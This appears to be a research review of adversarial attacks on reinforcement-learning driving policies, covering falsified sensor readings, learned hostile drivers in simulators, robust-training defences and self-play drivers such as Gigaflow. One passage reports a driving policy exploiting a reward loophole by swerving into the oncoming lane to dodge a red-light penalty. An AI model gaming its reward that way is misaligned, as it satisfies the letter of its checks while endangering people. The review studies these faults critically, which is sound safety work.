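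At each step, the attacker chooses whether to attack and which acceleration to try to induce in the car. A gradient attack then looks for false readings that produce this acceleration, changing each number by at most 0.05. The attacker gets a reward only when its interference leads to a collision. Attacks raised the share of episodes with a crash from at most 2 per cent to between 56 and 83 per cent, depending on the task and the algorithm used to train the cars. The attacker used about three of its four chances on average.

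Timing matters because most wrong decisions are harmless, like the slightly late braking in the earlier example. A learned attacker can wait until the car would have no time to correct a mistake, such as when it is about to turn across oncoming traffic.

The researchers' contribution was to have the attacker imitate successful earlier attacks at first and rely on them less as it improved. This "expert guidance" made training more reliable, but it was not the main cause of the damage. Under the same limit, an unguided attacker caused crashes in 39 to 83 per cent of episodes and did better than the guided attacker in one of the six comparisons.

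Two details make the result less alarming. If the network receives distances as a fraction of the 200-metre range within which it detects other vehicles, a change of 0.05 amounts to 10 metres, a sizeable error on a road. The cars had also trained for only 14,000 time steps, while each attacker trained for 512,000, about 37 times as many. The simulated wrestlers, by contrast, had trained for far longer than their attackers. A few false readings can clearly cause a crash, but they might be less effective against a thoroughly trained car.

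### Training against an attacker that wants a crash

Most defences train a car against an attacker that tries to lower the car's total reward. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that this reward also depends on speed, so the attacker may only slow the car down rather than cause a collision. The merging experiment supports this argument. Their method, IGCARL, rewards the attacker only for collisions. The attacker can falsify the readings at every time step and learns to plan several steps ahead.

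The car trains on the false readings, so its training includes the consequences of acting on them. Two constraints preserve its ordinary driving. Given true readings, it must choose actions that the attacker's value network predicts are unlikely to end in a crash. It must also choose similar accelerations for true and false readings.

The researchers tested a left turn in SUMO over 200 episodes. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and SAC are standard algorithms without a defence, and DARRL is an earlier robust method.

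| Attack budget | PPO | SAC | DARRL | IGCARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 58.7% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| 0.03 | 96.5% | 64.6% | 42.8% | 25.5% |
| 0.05 | 99.0% | 93.5% | 31.8% | 12.8% |

The entries are collision rates. Neither the PPO car nor the SAC car crashed without an attack, but at the smallest attack budget one crashed in more than half of episodes and the other almost never did. Testing only without attacks would have missed this difference. IGCARL had the lowest collision rates at the two larger budgets, which is good evidence that training against a learned attacker helps.

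However, IGCARL's collision rate halved when the budget grew from 0.03 to 0.05. This is suspicious because an attacker with the larger budget can use every false reading that the smaller one allows. If the same cars faced both budgets, the attack at 0.05 was far from the worst possible, and the true worst-case rate at that budget is at least 25.5 per cent. If the researchers trained separate cars for each budget, the two rates are not directly comparable.

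Fan, Wei and colleagues also added random errors of size 0.05. They measured how much the errors changed the car's acceleration, not whether it crashed, so this test does not show how much more dangerous deliberately chosen errors are than random ones. Small changes in acceleration are also weak evidence of safety. In a related test, cars trained with TD3, another standard algorithm, reacted less to small changes in their readings than cars trained with the other comparison methods, but they still crashed in 76.5 per cent of episodes against the learned attacker at a budget of 0.05.

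In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a car against an attacker that can strike only a limited number of times. They argue that constant attacks are unrealistic and make a car cautious even when it is in no danger. But rare attacks give the car few examples to learn from. If the attacker strikes in 3 of 30 steps, only one in ten training examples contains an attack. Their method, CARRL, therefore stores examples with and without attacks separately and trains on both. It also trains the car to respond similarly to true and false readings, but only on the examples with attacks, because the others would dilute the effect.

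In the standard test, CARRL had a collision rate of 3.67 per cent. The researchers report that this was 46.1 per cent lower than the rate for the methods they compared it with, which implies that those methods had a rate of about 6.8 per cent. Under continuous attacks, CARRL's success rate matched that of the best earlier methods and its collision rate was 26.83 per cent lower, so training against a few well-timed errors also helped against a different pattern of attack.

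### Attacks on the finished defences

Repaired versions of KataGo beat the attackers they had trained on but lost to new ones, so defended cars also need to be tested against new attackers. In the clearest example of such a test, by Shi and colleagues, the defence kept much of its advantage against the new attacker. The result would be more convincing if the attacker had sought only collisions and been able to choose which car to deceive.

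The test of R-CCMARL was partly adaptive, because the attacker computed each altered image from the finished network's weights. But the attacker always tried to cause the same mistake, full throttle and reversed steering, which the cars had trained to resist. Trying to cause a different one, such as stopping in another car's path, might have worked better. The attacker also computed the alteration for each time step separately, so it could not set up a crash over several steps.

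IGCARL's tests did include an attacker that plans ahead, and it also used the finished car's weights to compute the false readings. But Fan, Wei and colleagues do not say whether they retrained the part of the attacker that chooses the target acceleration. This could matter a great deal, because an attacker that learned to exploit an earlier version of the car may aim for actions that no longer cause a crash.

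R-CCMARL, IGCARL and CARRL all train a policy to respond little to small changes in its input, so a gradient attack may have almost no gradient to follow even if a harmful false reading exists within the budget. IGCARL's odd result at the largest budget could be an example. Training several new gradient-free attackers and reporting the most successful one would be a stronger test. CARRL's success against continuous attacks is encouraging, but an unfamiliar attack may not exploit the car's remaining weaknesses.

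### The cost in ordinary driving

Robust training can make an agent perform much worse when nobody is attacking it, as it did with the simulated four-legged robot of Li, Lv and colleagues. The driving studies report much smaller drops in performance. Without an attack, R-CCMARL reached 98 per cent of its goals, compared with 97 per cent for the version without robustness constraints. IGCARL had no collisions when undisturbed and drove at 12.57 m/s, about 4 per cent slower than the SAC car's 13.11 m/s, which adds a third of a second over 100 metres.

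These small losses in ordinary performance fit Li, Lv and colleagues' view that such losses are avoidable. The driving methods include terms that protect ordinary performance, and these may keep training from getting stuck at mediocre policies. In the merging experiment, the design without these terms did not benefit from training with the attacker. In its best run, the collision rate without false readings was 13.1 per cent, against 11.3 per cent for cars trained without false readings.

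But the driving tasks are short, and most of the undefended cars already succeeded nearly every time, so success rates are unlikely to show whether a defence makes ordinary driving worse. Some loss of performance also follows from the problem itself. If a reported position may be 10 metres wrong and the car cannot check it, the car must leave 10 metres more space to be safe, which adds about three quarters of a second to every gap at 13 m/s. A car that can correct the reading from memory needs less extra space, which may be why the full defence in the merging experiment improved both ordinary driving and driving under attack.

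### What the rest of the car can absorb

The policies in these experiments control the simulated car directly, but a complete driving system has other parts that may correct or block a bad decision. In November 2025, a study of driving systems from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for driving software, found that the whole system sometimes withstood an attack on its neural network. Collision rates for a policy alone may therefore overstate the danger to a complete car. Shi and colleagues suggest adding a safety verification module to their policy.

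The usefulness of such a module depends on where it gets its information. If another car reports a position nine metres from its true one, a radar reading would expose the error. If an altered camera image makes the policy choose full throttle, a separate lidar-based check could stop the car from driving into the one ahead. A successful attack on one component of a car is therefore not evidence that the others would fail too.

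Blocking a dangerous action also does not always defeat the attacker. A cautious system might brake whenever its sensors disagree, which would prevent many collisions but let an attacker stop the car at will. In the merging experiment, one car's unnecessary braking made two others brake. A full test would have to put complete driving systems in several cooperating cars, train an attacker against all of them together, and count delays as well as crashes.

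## Cars tested by a hostile driver in simulation

A hostile driver can make a car with a learned policy fail by how it drives nearby, without tampering with the car's sensors. At one simulated junction, two cars that had never hit each other began to crash after researchers added a third car trained as an attacker. However, a crash shows a weakness in the victim's policy only if the victim could have avoided it, and few studies separate avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a hostile driver against a fixed policy learned purely by self-play.

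As in the wrestling games, researchers train the attacker against a victim whose policy is frozen. But driving has no winner, so they must define success for the attacker, and a careless definition rewards it for ramming the victim.

### Two victims at a T-junction

*Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (Sharif and Marijan, 2021) describes MAD-ARL, an early test built in the CARLA simulator. Three cars start near a T-junction. Two are victims that should drive straight across, and the third is an attacker whose route turns left. Each car has its own network, which receives an 84-by-84-pixel colour image from a front camera and chooses among nine driving commands. The cars do not communicate.

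Sharif and Marijan first trained the victims without an attacker for about 300,000 time steps, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO). They then froze the victims and trained two attackers for about 58,000 steps each. Both attackers earned rewards for progress and speed. The "collision" attacker also earned 5 points for a collision and 0.05 for a departure from the lane or road. Of these two bonuses, the "off-road" attacker earned only the 0.05, which seems to be for the attacker's own departures. If so, the off-road attacker had no incentive to make the victims fail.

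It still did more damage than the collision attacker. In the table, "retrained" means the victims had trained further with that attacker on the road.

| Error | Victim | No attacker | Collision attacker | Collision attacker, retrained victims | Off-road attacker | Off-road attacker, retrained victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a car | 1 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| Hitting a car | 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
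| Hitting an object | 1 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Hitting an object | 2 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Leaving the lane | 1 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| Leaving the lane | 2 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.17 |

The entries are error rates within an episode, from 0 to 1, averaged over 50 episodes, not the share of episodes with a crash. So a car that stays jammed against another probably scores worse than one that bumps it briefly.

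The "no attacker" tests are not a fair comparison because they had no third car. Even a careful driver turning left might have caused some crashes, so the experiment needed one as a control. The test episodes were also about four times as long as the average training episode. Sharif and Marijan give this as a reason for the errors the victims made with no attacker present.

The victims also hit each other, which is the best sign that the off-road attacker did more than ram them, but the collision rates do not show how often they did so. Masking the attacker from the victims' camera images, as in the wrestling experiments, would help distinguish crashes caused by confusion from crashes caused by ramming.

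### Retraining against the same attacker

Retraining greatly reduced the damage from the off-road attacker, but the average time to the first collision hardly changed. It went from 13.8 to 15.2 seconds for one victim and from 14.5 to 14.2 seconds for the other. Sharif and Marijan explain that the retrained cars recovered after a first collision and drove on safely, so part of the improvement came from recovering after crashes rather than avoiding them.

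Retraining with the collision attacker made car collisions more frequent, although they started later. The second victim's rate of car collisions rose from 0.10 to 0.39. Sharif and Marijan conclude that cars that crash deliberately are poorly suited to training other cars, because the victims usually could not recover from a deliberate collision and so did not learn to avoid one.

The retrained victims faced only the attackers they had trained with, so MAD-ARL shows that they learned to cope with one odd driver, but not that they can cope with hostile drivers in general. Sharif and Marijan left retraining the attacker to future work. The simulated runner and KataGo also seemed repaired at the same stage, but new attackers then beat them.

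### Which victims held up better

A companion study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous and Adversarial Policies* (Sharif and Marijan, 2021), compared seven training algorithms. It trained cars at a four-way junction and tested them there and at an unfamiliar T-junction. Cars trained with A2C or IMPALA had no collisions, but only because they stood still. Cars trained with PPO were off the road for most of the four-way junction test, which suggests that MAD-ARL's PPO victims may also have been weak drivers.

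Only the two best drivers, trained with A3C and TD3, faced attackers. The A3C car was more robust on most measures. Under attack, its lane-departure rate never exceeded 0.31, while the TD3 car's reached 0.80, and its highest rate of hitting other cars was 0.35, compared with 0.57 for the TD3 car. However, the two cars faced different attackers. The A3C car chose from a fixed list of commands and faced five attackers that did the same, while the TD3 car set its controls continuously and faced two attackers that also did so.

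A tester who used only one attacker at one junction could easily have declared the A3C car safe. At the four-way junction, three of the five attackers never made it hit another car, while the PPO attacker produced the collision rate of 0.35. At the T-junction, the PPO attacker caused no collisions with other cars, and only the IMPALA attacker did.

### Adversarial traffic on a motorway

Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained hostile cars on a simulated four-lane motorway. The victim is a learned PPO driver, although the abstract could give the impression that the victims are rule-based. The PPO driver trained among rule-based cars, which follow fixed formulas for keeping their distance and changing lanes. The researchers then froze the driver and replaced those cars with learned attackers.

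The attacker earns 1 point if only the victim crashes and 0.5 if both crash, and loses 1 if it crashes alone. The penalty discourages reckless driving, but the attacker still earns points by ramming the victim. Suppose it can either ram the victim, for a certain 0.5, or try to trick it into hitting someone else, which works with probability $p$ and otherwise scores 0. The trick earns $p$ on average, so ramming is better whenever the trick works less than half the time. A reward of zero or less when both cars crash would remove this incentive.

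The attackers lowered the victim's reward. A new driver trained among them earned more reward and lasted longer, averaged over 100 runs. Srinivasan and colleagues don't report collision rates, so readers can't tell how many crashes came from ramming. They also tested the new driver only against the attackers it had trained with.

### When a crash reveals a fault

Suppose a victim is travelling at 15 m/s when an attacker pulls in ahead of it at a steady 10 m/s. If the victim needs half a second to react and can then brake at 8 m/s², the gap shrinks by

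$$5 \times 0.5 + \frac{5^2}{2 \times 8} \approx 4.1 \text{ metres}$$

before the speeds match. If the attacker pulls in 10 metres ahead and the victim hits it, the victim's policy has a fault. If it pulls in 2 metres ahead, braking could not have prevented the crash, and a collision count would treat both cases alike.

Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, turn this distinction into a constraint on the attacker. Let $J(\pi, \phi)$ be the expected return of a driving policy $\pi$ in a scene $\phi$ that includes the attacker's path. The attacker looks for the scene that is worst for the victim $\pi_\theta$ while leaving some policy a safe way through:

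$$\min_{\phi} J(\pi_\theta, \phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{\pi} J(\pi, \phi) \ge \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the lowest return that counts as safe.

A realistic attack can be unavoidable. For example, real drivers sometimes run into the back of stationary cars, and the driver in front can seldom avoid the collision. An avoidable attack can also be unrealistic, as MAD-ARL's off-road driver may be. Realism matters for estimating how often a failure would happen on a road, but deciding whether the policy is at fault depends on whether it could have avoided the crash.

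### Holding attackers to avoidable situations

The simplest limits on the attacking cars are physical. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) capped the attackers' acceleration and steering and still produced 208 crashes in 630 runs against a rule-based driver. Such caps rule out impossible manoeuvres, but an attacker can still ram another car at normal acceleration.

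Another early paper, *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2021), screens the starting scenes. It keeps a scene only if the tested car moves at some point and another car comes within 10 metres without being behind it. This removes scenes where the tested car cannot escape. But the attack happens after the screening and may cause a crash with a different car from the one that passed the check.

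Later methods restrict the attack. *FREA* (2024) estimates which situations the victim can still escape and trains the attacker to keep the victim within them. *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2024) rewards a "teacher" for scenes that a "student" fails but the teacher can complete without a collision. The teacher's run shows that a solution exists, but the teacher drives every car in it, so those cars may be more cooperative than the student's opponents.

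Mei and colleagues used a rule-based expert driver instead. The expert took the victim's place in a replay of each attack, and the attack counted as solvable if the expert avoided a collision and completed at least 85 per cent of the route. After Mei and colleagues adjusted the attack generator to prefer solvable attacks, the number of unsolvable ones fell from 606 to 20, out of about 15,400, while the average minimum time to collision stayed at about 0.58 seconds.

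This standard favors the attacker, because the expert knows the attacker's path in advance. An ordinary driver learns of a swerve only when it begins and may have no time left to react. A fairer test would give the expert only what the victim can observe. Still, the work helps explain why MAD-ARL's retraining failed. When every action ends in a crash, the reward does not separate good driving from bad, and Mei and colleagues warn that a car trained on such scenes may become overcautious or stop learning.

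None of the attackers in MAD-ARL, its companion study or the motorway experiment had to leave the victim a way to avoid a collision. Real faults in the victim may have caused some of the collisions, but the results do not show how common those faults are.

*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses language models to write test scenes and an automatic rule to label each collision as avoidable or unavoidable. In one set-up, only 40 per cent of the collisions of CARLA's built-in autopilot were avoidable, compared with 84 per cent for a learned driver. Counting every collision as a fault would have more than doubled the autopilot's total.

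### Realistic attackers in 2026

Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Adversaries*, trained hostile traffic that has to move like real traffic. They took a model that had learned from driving records to predict how surrounding cars will move, and trained it to turn at most two cars in a scene into attackers. They tested seven driving planners, some rule-based and some learned. The planners' average score fell only from 70.24 to 67.46 out of 100. The attackers mainly slowed the planners and reduced their safety margins. Collision scores changed little, and two planners' scores improved slightly.

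This is encouraging but weak evidence of robustness. The attackers had trained against only one of the seven planners, and that one lost the most, 4.15 points. Less realistic attackers also caused more disruption. Nie and colleagues then trained a new planner against the frozen attackers, and it lost 3.14 points. They call this self-play, but the planner and the attackers each trained only once, and no new attacker trained against the finished planner.

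*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) instead trains the attacker and the driver in turn, because a fixed attacker becomes outdated as the driver improves. The attacker's reward is the negative of the driver's whole reward. The paper argues that an attacker rewarded only for collisions misses other failures, such as leaving the road. Fan, Wei and colleagues preferred a collision-only reward in their work on false sensor readings. Testers could cover both concerns by training one attacker with each reward.

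### Drivers trained by self-play

The closest test of a self-play driver uses unfamiliar rather than hostile traffic. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained drivers by self-play for up to 100 billion agent steps, far more than MAD-ARL's victims. They counted only collisions that the tested car caused, not those in which another car rammed it. A driver trained with a simple reward caused almost no collisions among copies of itself, but its collision rate was about ten times as high among rule-based cars, and more training brought no steady improvement.

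On 1,000 difficult scenes, self-play drivers scored 59 out of 100 among drivers like themselves, 46 among aggressive drivers and 40 among cautious ones. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Even traffic that isn't aggressive can therefore make these drivers fail, and none of the other drivers had been trained to do so. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) also found that self-play drivers relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate, which a hostile driver might exploit.

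*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested a camera-based driver that had learned from a self-play teacher, and the tests included cars that try to cause collisions. A rival driver, DrivoR, outran some of these attackers simply because it tended to drive fast. Fixed attackers can therefore make speeding look like robustness. An attacker trained against DrivoR could learn to wait further ahead.

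The missing experiment should be computationally feasible, because the simulator that Distelzweig and colleagues used runs about 9,000 times as fast as nuPlan, a standard simulator for testing planners. Researchers could freeze one of the self-play drivers, train several attackers against it and penalise each attacker for collisions that the frozen driver could not have avoided.

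## Driving policies trained at scale against copies of themselves

Most of the simulated cars that researchers have attacked with hostile drivers had little training. Apple's Gigaflow (2025), by contrast, trained one policy by self-play over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. In a later test its cars averaged 3 million kilometres between incidents, but they all ran the same policy with the same careful settings. Smaller self-play drivers crash far more often in unfamiliar traffic.

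### How Gigaflow trains its drivers

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) simulates 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. A full training run covers a trillion agent steps, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes under ten days on one machine with eight graphics cards.

A single policy controls every road user, from pedestrians and cyclists to lorries. Its reported size is six million parameters, but half of these belong to the critic used in training. The policy receives the road layout, its own vehicle's state, and the position, speed and size of up to 20 nearby road users, but not their destinations. At each step it chooses one of 12 actions, each of which pairs one of four forward changes in acceleration with one of three sideways changes.

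If all the copies wanted the same thing, each would learn to deal only with drivers like itself. Gigaflow therefore gives each agent its own randomly weighted reward, a technique called reward conditioning. For example, an agent that crashes at speed $v$ receives

$$R_{\text{collision}} = -(\alpha + 0.1\,|v|),$$

with $\alpha$ drawn evenly between 0 and 3. At 10 m/s, a crash costs the most careless agent 1 point and the most careful one 4. Other weights govern comfort, lane-keeping and red lights. The policy receives its own agent's weights as an input, but not anyone else's, so a careful car has no direct way to tell whether a reckless one is approaching. Some agents run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic.

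The simulator also varies each vehicle's size and its response to steering and throttle. It adds noise to the vehicle's state and movement, and randomises or removes traffic lights. Up to 5 per cent of agents occasionally stop seeing other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent brake sharply at arbitrary moments. The policy does not train on these agents' own experience, so it can learn to handle their lapses without imitating them.

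Most driving soon becomes routine, and the critic predicts the outcome almost perfectly. Gigaflow discards the roughly 80 per cent of steps that went about as well as predicted and trains on the rest. Rare positions had little influence on what KataGo learned from self-play in Go. Gigaflow's random drivers create more odd situations, and the filter gives those situations more weight, but it can only select from ones that have occurred.

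### Results in other simulators

The researchers tested the policy, without further training, on three benchmarks that other groups had built. On nuPlan it scored 93.8 out of 100, against 92.2 for the best earlier system. On Longest6, a set of long CARLA routes, it scored 92, against 83 for the best earlier driver. In Waymax, which starts from recorded traffic scenes, it collided in 0.43 per cent of scenes, against 4.59 per cent for the best earlier learned driver in the comparison.

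The surrounding cars in these tests followed hand-written rules instead of running copies of the policy. The results are therefore good evidence that the policy copes with ordinary traffic it did not train with.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also reviewed each of the 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes. They attributed 55.6 per cent to the benchmark's cars making a collision unavoidable, for example by swerving straight into the tested car. Another 41.7 per cent had already happened when the scene began, usually with a pedestrian overlapping the tested car. They judged the other five avoidable and the policy's fault. In nuPlan they counted 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes and blamed none on the policy.

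The researchers published videos of the failures, but they were judging their own system. Putting an expert driver in control of the car, as Mei and colleagues did with their attacks, would better test whether a collision was avoidable.

Even if the count of five is right, it implies a much higher collision rate than the figure of 3 million kilometres does. Each Waymax scene lasts eight seconds, so the full set contains about 98 hours of driving, with one avoidable collision about every 20 hours. In the self-play test, the average car drove for 17.5 years, or about 150,000 hours, between incidents. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the Waymax scenes include errors in the recorded data and are probably harder than ordinary driving. But the gap is a good reason not to treat the self-play figure as a crash rate for mixed traffic.

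### Three million kilometres among copies

The researchers changed the simulator considerably for the long test.

| Setting | Training | Long test |
|---|---|---|
| Driving style | Random for each agent | Safety-first for all |
| Noise in vehicle movement | Yes | No |
| Traffic lights | Random timing, some missing | CARLA's standard system |
| Decisions per second | 3.3 | 15 |
| Road users in each world | 1 to 150 | 50 |
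| Other road users observed | Up to 20 | Up to 40 |
| Length of road users | 0.8 to 7 metres | 2 to 5.5 metres |

They also made vehicles appear 10 centimetres larger on each side, which encourages drivers to leave more room. They counted any collision or departure from the road as an incident.

These settings suit one of the researchers' aims, a traffic simulator that can run for a long time without crashes. For comparison, they cite an average of about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States. But human drivers share the road with strangers, drive in all weather, and have to work out where everything is from what they see.

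*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, a later study from the University of Tartu in Estonia, suggests how much the safety-first settings may matter. Its agents also had random collision penalties, with weights between 0 and 1. About a fifth of all pairs of agents would include a careless one, with a weight below 0.1, but such agents were involved in 49 per cent of collisions. Pairs with a careless driver therefore crashed about four times as often as other pairs, almost regardless of how careful the second driver was. When all the drivers around a careful policy are careful too, it avoids a risk that it could not remove by itself.

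The long test also leaves out perception, since the policy works with positions and speeds instead of camera images or radar signals. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge this and write that such policies must be transferred to physical vehicles before anyone can claim they work there. They also didn't train anything to look for failures, so the test doesn't show how the cars would respond to a driver that had learned to make them crash.

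### A smaller system trained on a map of Tartu

The Tartu researchers set out in 2026 to build a similar system that could eventually drive a real car in their city. They trained it in the PufferDrive simulator on a detailed map with 436 kilometres of lanes. Each episode placed 32 agents in a 200-by-200-metre area with parked cars and pedestrians on fixed paths.

The two networks each had about 600,000 parameters, a tenth of Gigaflow's six million. Both counts include the policy and the critic. One network was a transformer, and the other used Deep Sets, a design closer to Gigaflow's. The transformer trained on 57 years of driving and the Deep Sets network on 630 years, both far less than Gigaflow.

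| Driver | Collision rate in Waymax | Driving score on Longest6 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Sets | 4.32% | 18 |
| Transformer | 2.20% | 23 |
| Gigaflow | 0.43% | 92 |

Across three sets of CARLA routes, the Tartu transformer collided with vehicles and pedestrians at a rate broadly similar to Gigaflow's. Its driving scores were low mostly because it ran red lights and stop signs, left the route or got stuck.

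Randomly varying how cars responded during training prepared the policy for a vehicle that handled differently. The researchers gave each simulated car slightly different responses to steering and acceleration, and hid these differences from the policy. Policies trained without this variation steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress.

### Faults in the reward, the training and the driver's robustness

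The red-light failures came mostly from mismatched or incomplete rules. Of 110 violations that the researchers reviewed, about 84 per cent occurred when a light changed after the car had crossed the line, which CARLA penalises but their training did not. In the other 16 per cent, the policy exploited a gap in the rules. The simulator marked each red light with a line across the incoming lane only, so the car avoided the penalty by swinging into the oncoming lane and passing beside the line.

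The loophole is dangerous, but it isn't a failure to cope with other drivers, because it would exist on an empty road. Adding a penalty for driving through the junction on red should close it. The same goes for many of the stop-sign violations. Training included no penalty for crossing a stop line because most stop lines in Tartu mark places to give way. In 62 per cent of 117 violations, the car had nobody to give way to, while in 14 per cent it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

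Other failures look more like a lack of skill. In 32 per cent of 56 Waymax failures, the car hit the edge of the road because it drove too close or turned away too sharply. It also stopped halfway through tight turns it had room to complete, perhaps because the Tartu map had few turns like them. More training might help, but the evidence on scale is mixed. The transformer had half the collision rate of the Deep Sets network after less than a tenth as much driving. Larger networks were hardly better in early experiments.

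A driving policy is not robust if it drives well among familiar partners but badly among others. The clearest warning of this comes from 63 scenes in which two copies of the policy met at a junction or roundabout, one on the main road and the other facing a stop line. They never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of scenes. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one scene.

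The two copies had evidently learned a way to decide which car goes first, but it depended little on the stop line. This method works as long as both cars use it. A human on the main road would expect the self-play car to wait, while that car might drive as if the human would slow down. The test doesn't show whether it would brake in time if the human kept going.

CARLA's rule-based cars exposed some of this dependence. When the Tartu car pulled out to overtake and met oncoming traffic, both vehicles sometimes braked and stayed stopped because neither backed off. Two of the transformer's 15 collisions with other vehicles happened because it did not give way at a four-way stop.

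The policy does not always give way to pedestrians either. In 64 scenes with a pedestrian walking over a crossing, the car stopped in 14 per cent, passed behind the pedestrian in 71 per cent and drove in front in 15 per cent. The training included no specific reward for giving way to pedestrians, so this may again be a reward problem rather than a lack of robustness.

### Collisions among unfamiliar traffic

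Distelzweig and colleagues tested a self-play driver in 1,000 difficult scenes. It had about 614,000 parameters and a fixed reward. They also tested a hybrid that normally follows a rule-based planner. When that planner finds no acceptable path, the hybrid simulates the self-play driver's eight most likely actions for one second each and picks the best.

| Surrounding cars | Self-play: at-fault collisions | Self-play: goals reached | Hybrid: at-fault collisions | Hybrid: goals reached |
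|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play drivers of the same kind | 0.5% | 96.9% | 0.3% | 95.3% |
| Rule-based | 4.0% | 80.2% | 0.8% | 76.7% |
| Trained to imitate people | 4.6% | 81.5% | 2.3% | 84.0% |
| Cautious self-play drivers | 5.1% | 69.6% | 3.6% | 60.1% |
| Replayed human drivers | 21.2% | 63.7% | 11.5% | 70.2% |

Some of the 21.2 per cent may be collisions that a real driver would have prevented, because the replayed cars cannot react. But the rule-based planner on its own had a collision rate of only 3.1 per cent among the same replayed cars. This was partly because it drove too cautiously, and it reached only 21.2 per cent of its goals. The self-play driver went ahead when it was safe only if the other car gave way.

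The hybrid roughly halved the collisions among replayed cars and reached more goals. A simple check on a learned policy's actions can therefore make up for some of its weaknesses. But the check assumes that other cars keep a constant speed and direction, so a hostile driver could mislead it by changing course at the last moment.

These tests did not include Gigaflow, whose reward conditioning Distelzweig and colleagues regard as a convincing answer to the problem. They trained their own conditioned driver for 100 billion steps, a tenth as many as Gigaflow. Among rule-based cars, it caused collisions in 3.7 per cent of the hard scenes, hardly better than the other driver's 4.0 per cent. Random rewards alone do not seem to be enough at this scale. Gigaflow's better results may come from its longer training, its noise and erratic drivers, or all of these together.

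### Retrying failed drives

A policy can also keep making the same mistakes after more self-play. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started with a reward-conditioned driving policy that had trained for 100 billion steps and tested it in Distelzweig and colleagues' hard scenes among eight kinds of traffic. The policy ran out of time in 23.1 per cent of runs, often because it kept waiting for a gap, and caused a collision in only 3.75 per cent. Another billion steps of ordinary self-play fixed only 4.9 per cent of the timeouts.

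CounterPlay uses the same amount of extra training differently. When a drive fails, the method returns to the last moment when the critic's estimate of the car's prospects was still fairly good. It then retries the drive from there in five styles, from cautious to aggressive, while the other cars react. A retry counts only if the car reaches its goal without making any other vehicle crash or leave the road, or do so earlier than it otherwise would have. The retry must also succeed a second time with new random choices. The policy then learns to drive as it did in the successful retries, but under its normal settings.

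The method raised the average score from 58.5 to 66.6 out of 100 and fixed 45.9 per cent of the timeouts. With retries only in the original style, the score was 59.8. The network could therefore already handle many of these situations, but only when set to a different driving style.

The gain was mainly in progress rather than safety. CounterPlay reduced the at-fault collision rate from 3.75 to 2.57 per cent, while ordinary self-play reduced it to 2.17 per cent. Making the original driver more aggressive raised its score to 69.9 and its collision rate to 4.38 per cent.

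Timeouts matter for robustness because a car that waits indefinitely is easy to block. CounterPlay made timeouts less common in ordinary traffic, and its advantage over continued self-play was largest among replayed human drivers. But none of the eight kinds of traffic included a car that had learned to obstruct it. Going ahead more readily could help against a car that blocks the road but hurt against one that tries to cause a crash.

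Wei and colleagues also tried anchoring self-play to human driving by adapting SPICED, a method that penalises a policy for departing from another policy trained to imitate recorded drivers. This could teach a car human conventions, such as who waits at a stop line. The anchored policy scored an average of 69.9 on ordinary scenes, compared with 68.2 for continued self-play, but both scored 58.7 on the hard scenes. When the other cars replayed recorded human driving, anchoring helped in the hard scenes but hurt in the ordinary ones. The test added human data only in a short final stage, so it is weak evidence about policies anchored from the start.

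### Self-play from camera images

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* extends self-play to policies that drive from images. Its simulator, Gigapixel, draws a simplified world in which cars and pedestrians are plain boxes. Training directly from these images by trial and error would take too long, so the researchers first train a small teacher by self-play on exact positions. A larger student then drives every car in the simulator using images alone, and at each step learns to match the path the teacher would take. Finally, the researchers adapt the student's vision to real photographs and leave its planning unchanged.

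They tested the student in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets from recordings. They also compared self-play with two simpler training methods: one in which only one car in each scene learned, and behaviour cloning, in which the student learned from fixed examples and never practised driving.

| Training | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 45.2 | 22.7 | 10.9 | 4.9 | 18.6 |
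| One learning car | 61.8 | 32.0 | 15.1 | 24.3 | 30.1 |
| Self-play | 65.8 | 38.8 | 13.1 | 24.6 | 33.2 |

Training improved scores greatly, but having the policy control all the cars instead of one added only about three points out of 100 on average. That gain came entirely from the easy and medium scenes. It made almost no difference in the extreme scenes, where the surrounding cars are most hostile. Self-play among cooperative copies may include too little hostile driving to prepare the policy for it.

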